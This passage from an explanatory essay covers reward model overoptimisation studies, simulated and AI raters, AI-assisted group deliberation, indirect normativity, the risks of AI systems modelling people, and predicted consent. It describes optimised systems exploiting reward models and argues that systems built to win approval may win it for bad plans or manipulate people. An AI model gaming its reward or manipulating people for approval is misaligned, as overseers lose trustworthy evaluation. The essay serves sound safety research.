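Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

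*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Dubois and colleagues also found the rise and fall with human raters, and reproduced it with 13 simulated raters with added random noise. A single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce it, because its choices varied much less than people's. A developer who relied on that prompt would have kept optimising for too long.

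The noisier simulated raters were more realistic and better for studying training methods, but GPT-4's consistent choices were better for training a system for actual use. People preferred the answers of a system trained on GPT-4's choices to those of a reference model 50 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a system trained on the noisier raters' choices and 55 percent for one trained on human choices.

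The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels on the optimised system's own answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank, especially when the labels from every earlier round were kept, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original language model worked best, because a system that had already over-optimised was hard to repair.

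The number of labels also limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. When log M is the smaller term, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M fitted the peak reward closely. These labels also came from a gold model, so how quickly the returns from additional human labels diminish is still untested.

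Developers can use fewer human labels by combining them with AI labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites work that uses a small set of human labels to correct for bias in a large set of AI labels, much as statistical calibration does for surveys. But a correction measured on ordinary answers may not hold for heavily optimised ones, so some of the human labels have to be for answers from the optimised system.

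### Simulated participation in group decisions

Predictions of approval can also help groups write a joint statement. In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, each participant writes an opinion on a question such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model drafts group statements, and a reward model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants then criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

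Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that their 5,734 participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who did at just over 56 percent. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards, and that the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight. A wrong prediction does limited damage in this design because participants read the statement and can reject it.

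Approval of the statement does not show that consensus was the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people form their own views by reasoning together. A group could approve a statement because it avoids the point its members disagree on.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a system that looks for several statements instead of one. In its test, 100 people wrote their opinions about chatbots. A language model wrote statements to suit particular subsets of these people and predicted how much each person would like any new statement. A voting rule then chose five statements so that each body of opinion was represented in proportion to its size. Of 100 participants who checked the result, 93 felt mostly or perfectly represented. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*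 (2025) describes a successor, built on GPT-4o, that needs only some text about each person and doesn't require those people to see the statements chosen to represent them.

Other systems would take part in the discussion on a person's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that AI can summarise thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuned language models to write as individual participants in discussions like those the Habermas Machine runs. They consider a representative good if the group's outcome is as valuable to the participants as it would have been with the real person, even if the representative's wording differs from what that person would have written.

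A bad representative can meet that standard. If four members of a group of five agree, the final statement may be the same whatever the fifth person's representative writes. Jarrett and colleagues' definition guards against this by taking the worst result over a set of decision procedures, so the protection depends on whether the set includes procedures in which one dissenter can change the outcome. They used records of earlier discussions in which participants had approved or criticised statements based on their own words. Before anyone delegates a real decision, the person represented should at least read what the representative wrote and be able to correct it.

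### What people would conclude after long reflection

A model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would still reproduce their hasty judgements and mistakes. In *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious target than predicting such choices. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a procedure for finding the right goal instead of writing down the goal itself.

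Christiano's procedure begins with a mathematical model of a real person, inferred from detailed data about them. It then defines a hypothetical situation in which this simulated person has practically unlimited time and computing power to study, run further simulations and consult others before writing down a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever function the simulated person would write. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI can reason about its likely result, just as a mathematician can prove facts about a number too large to write out.

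The proposal depends on the model continuing to think as the person would throughout a very long process. If each of 1,000 steps had a 0.1 percent chance of departing from the person's thinking, the chance of no departure would be about 37 percent. Some departures would correct themselves, as people's own errors sometimes do, but others would affect every later step. Centaur had this problem on a small scale when its own choices replaced a person's in the transcript.

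This is an extreme form of the extrapolator's circle, because nobody has made the judgement to be predicted. Researchers can still collect indirect evidence by extending the one-week test of considered moral judgements, described earlier, to a month and then a year. A model that failed after a week would be a poor guide to a thousand years, and even one that succeeded after a year would deserve more trust in its predictions for two years than for a thousand.

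Researchers could also simulate the reflection starting with different people and vary the order of the arguments. If the conclusions diverged, there would be no single result for the AI to aim at. Agreement would be weaker evidence that such a result exists, since simulated people running on one language model share its biases.

A third approach is to show people the predicted conclusion with the reasons for it and ask whether they accept it. Some would accept it only because the system argued well. To measure this, researchers could have the same system argue for the opposite conclusion to a second random group. If both groups were equally convinced, their acceptance would reflect the persuasion, not the conclusion's merits.

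### Risks of modelling people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that AI systems that model people carry risks of their own. Their first concern is that modelling people makes audits less independent. People's approval of a system's plans is separate evidence that the plans are good if developers built the system without predicting human approval. But a system built to predict and obtain approval may win it for bad plans as well as good ones, just as the options that exploited the reward model won high scores.

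They also worry that a system with a detailed model of people could manipulate them more easily, and that a detailed enough simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally. They recommend more research on systems that do useful work, for example in engineering, while modelling people as little as possible.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge an obvious objection to avoiding human models: people decide what counts as useful. A system that knows nothing about people may design a bridge that stands up but that nobody can comfortably cross. Another objection, which has grown stronger since 2019, is that it is too late for today's leading systems to avoid human models altogether, because they learn from human writing and can predict many human answers without special training.

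Neither reply resolves the concern about audits. Developers can keep some raters and questions out of training and use them only for the final check. This catches a system that has learned the quirks of particular raters, but not one that has learned what persuades people in general. To catch the latter, developers need checks that do not depend on anyone's impression, such as running a program to see whether it works or comparing a medical prediction with the patient's later outcome.

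### Predicted consent

Accurately predicting what people want does not establish who has the right to decide. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, they extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, and the designers may overrule them. Dubois and colleagues' crowdworkers fit this role, since the researchers kept only the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with them more than 70 percent of the time. In the second, raters provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. In the third, they have authority, like a small legislature, and their decision gives developers a reason to act even if the developers think it is mistaken.

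A model can take over the first two roles if it is accurate enough, but accuracy does not give it authority. According to Coyne, raters can acquire authority when they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers have agreed to let them decide. A simulated respondent is not a member of the public, so it cannot acquire authority this way even if it accurately predicts how people would vote, just as perfect opinion polls could not replace elections.

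Suppose a model predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether each of 10,000 patients would let a company use their medical records. If the company acts on the predictions, it will misjudge 500 patients. The other 9,500 also lose something, because they have no chance to refuse, ask for better terms or change their minds. The predictions give the company information, but they don't give patients the control they would have if they were asked.

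Predicting people's judgements is easier to justify when asking them is impossible. Doctors treating an unconscious patient may have to act on their best estimate of what the patient would want, but once the patient wakes up, they have to ask. Similarly, developers training an AI system make too many small choices to put each one to a vote, but they can publish the general rules and let people challenge them.

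For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. A model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its systems, agreed with them about 80 percent of the time. Participants also wrote and rated criteria for good answers. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria into scores and tested them on new answers, partly with new people. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60 percent of the time and matched the group's overall ranking on about 75 percent of pairs.

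In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but OpenAI kept authority over the rules, adopting some of the changes their answers suggested and setting others aside. The company acknowledges that so much automation may weaken the legitimacy of the process, and that it did not check its final proposals with participants. It could have sent them the proposed wording and published their votes, but they would have had authority only if OpenAI had agreed in advance to follow the result.
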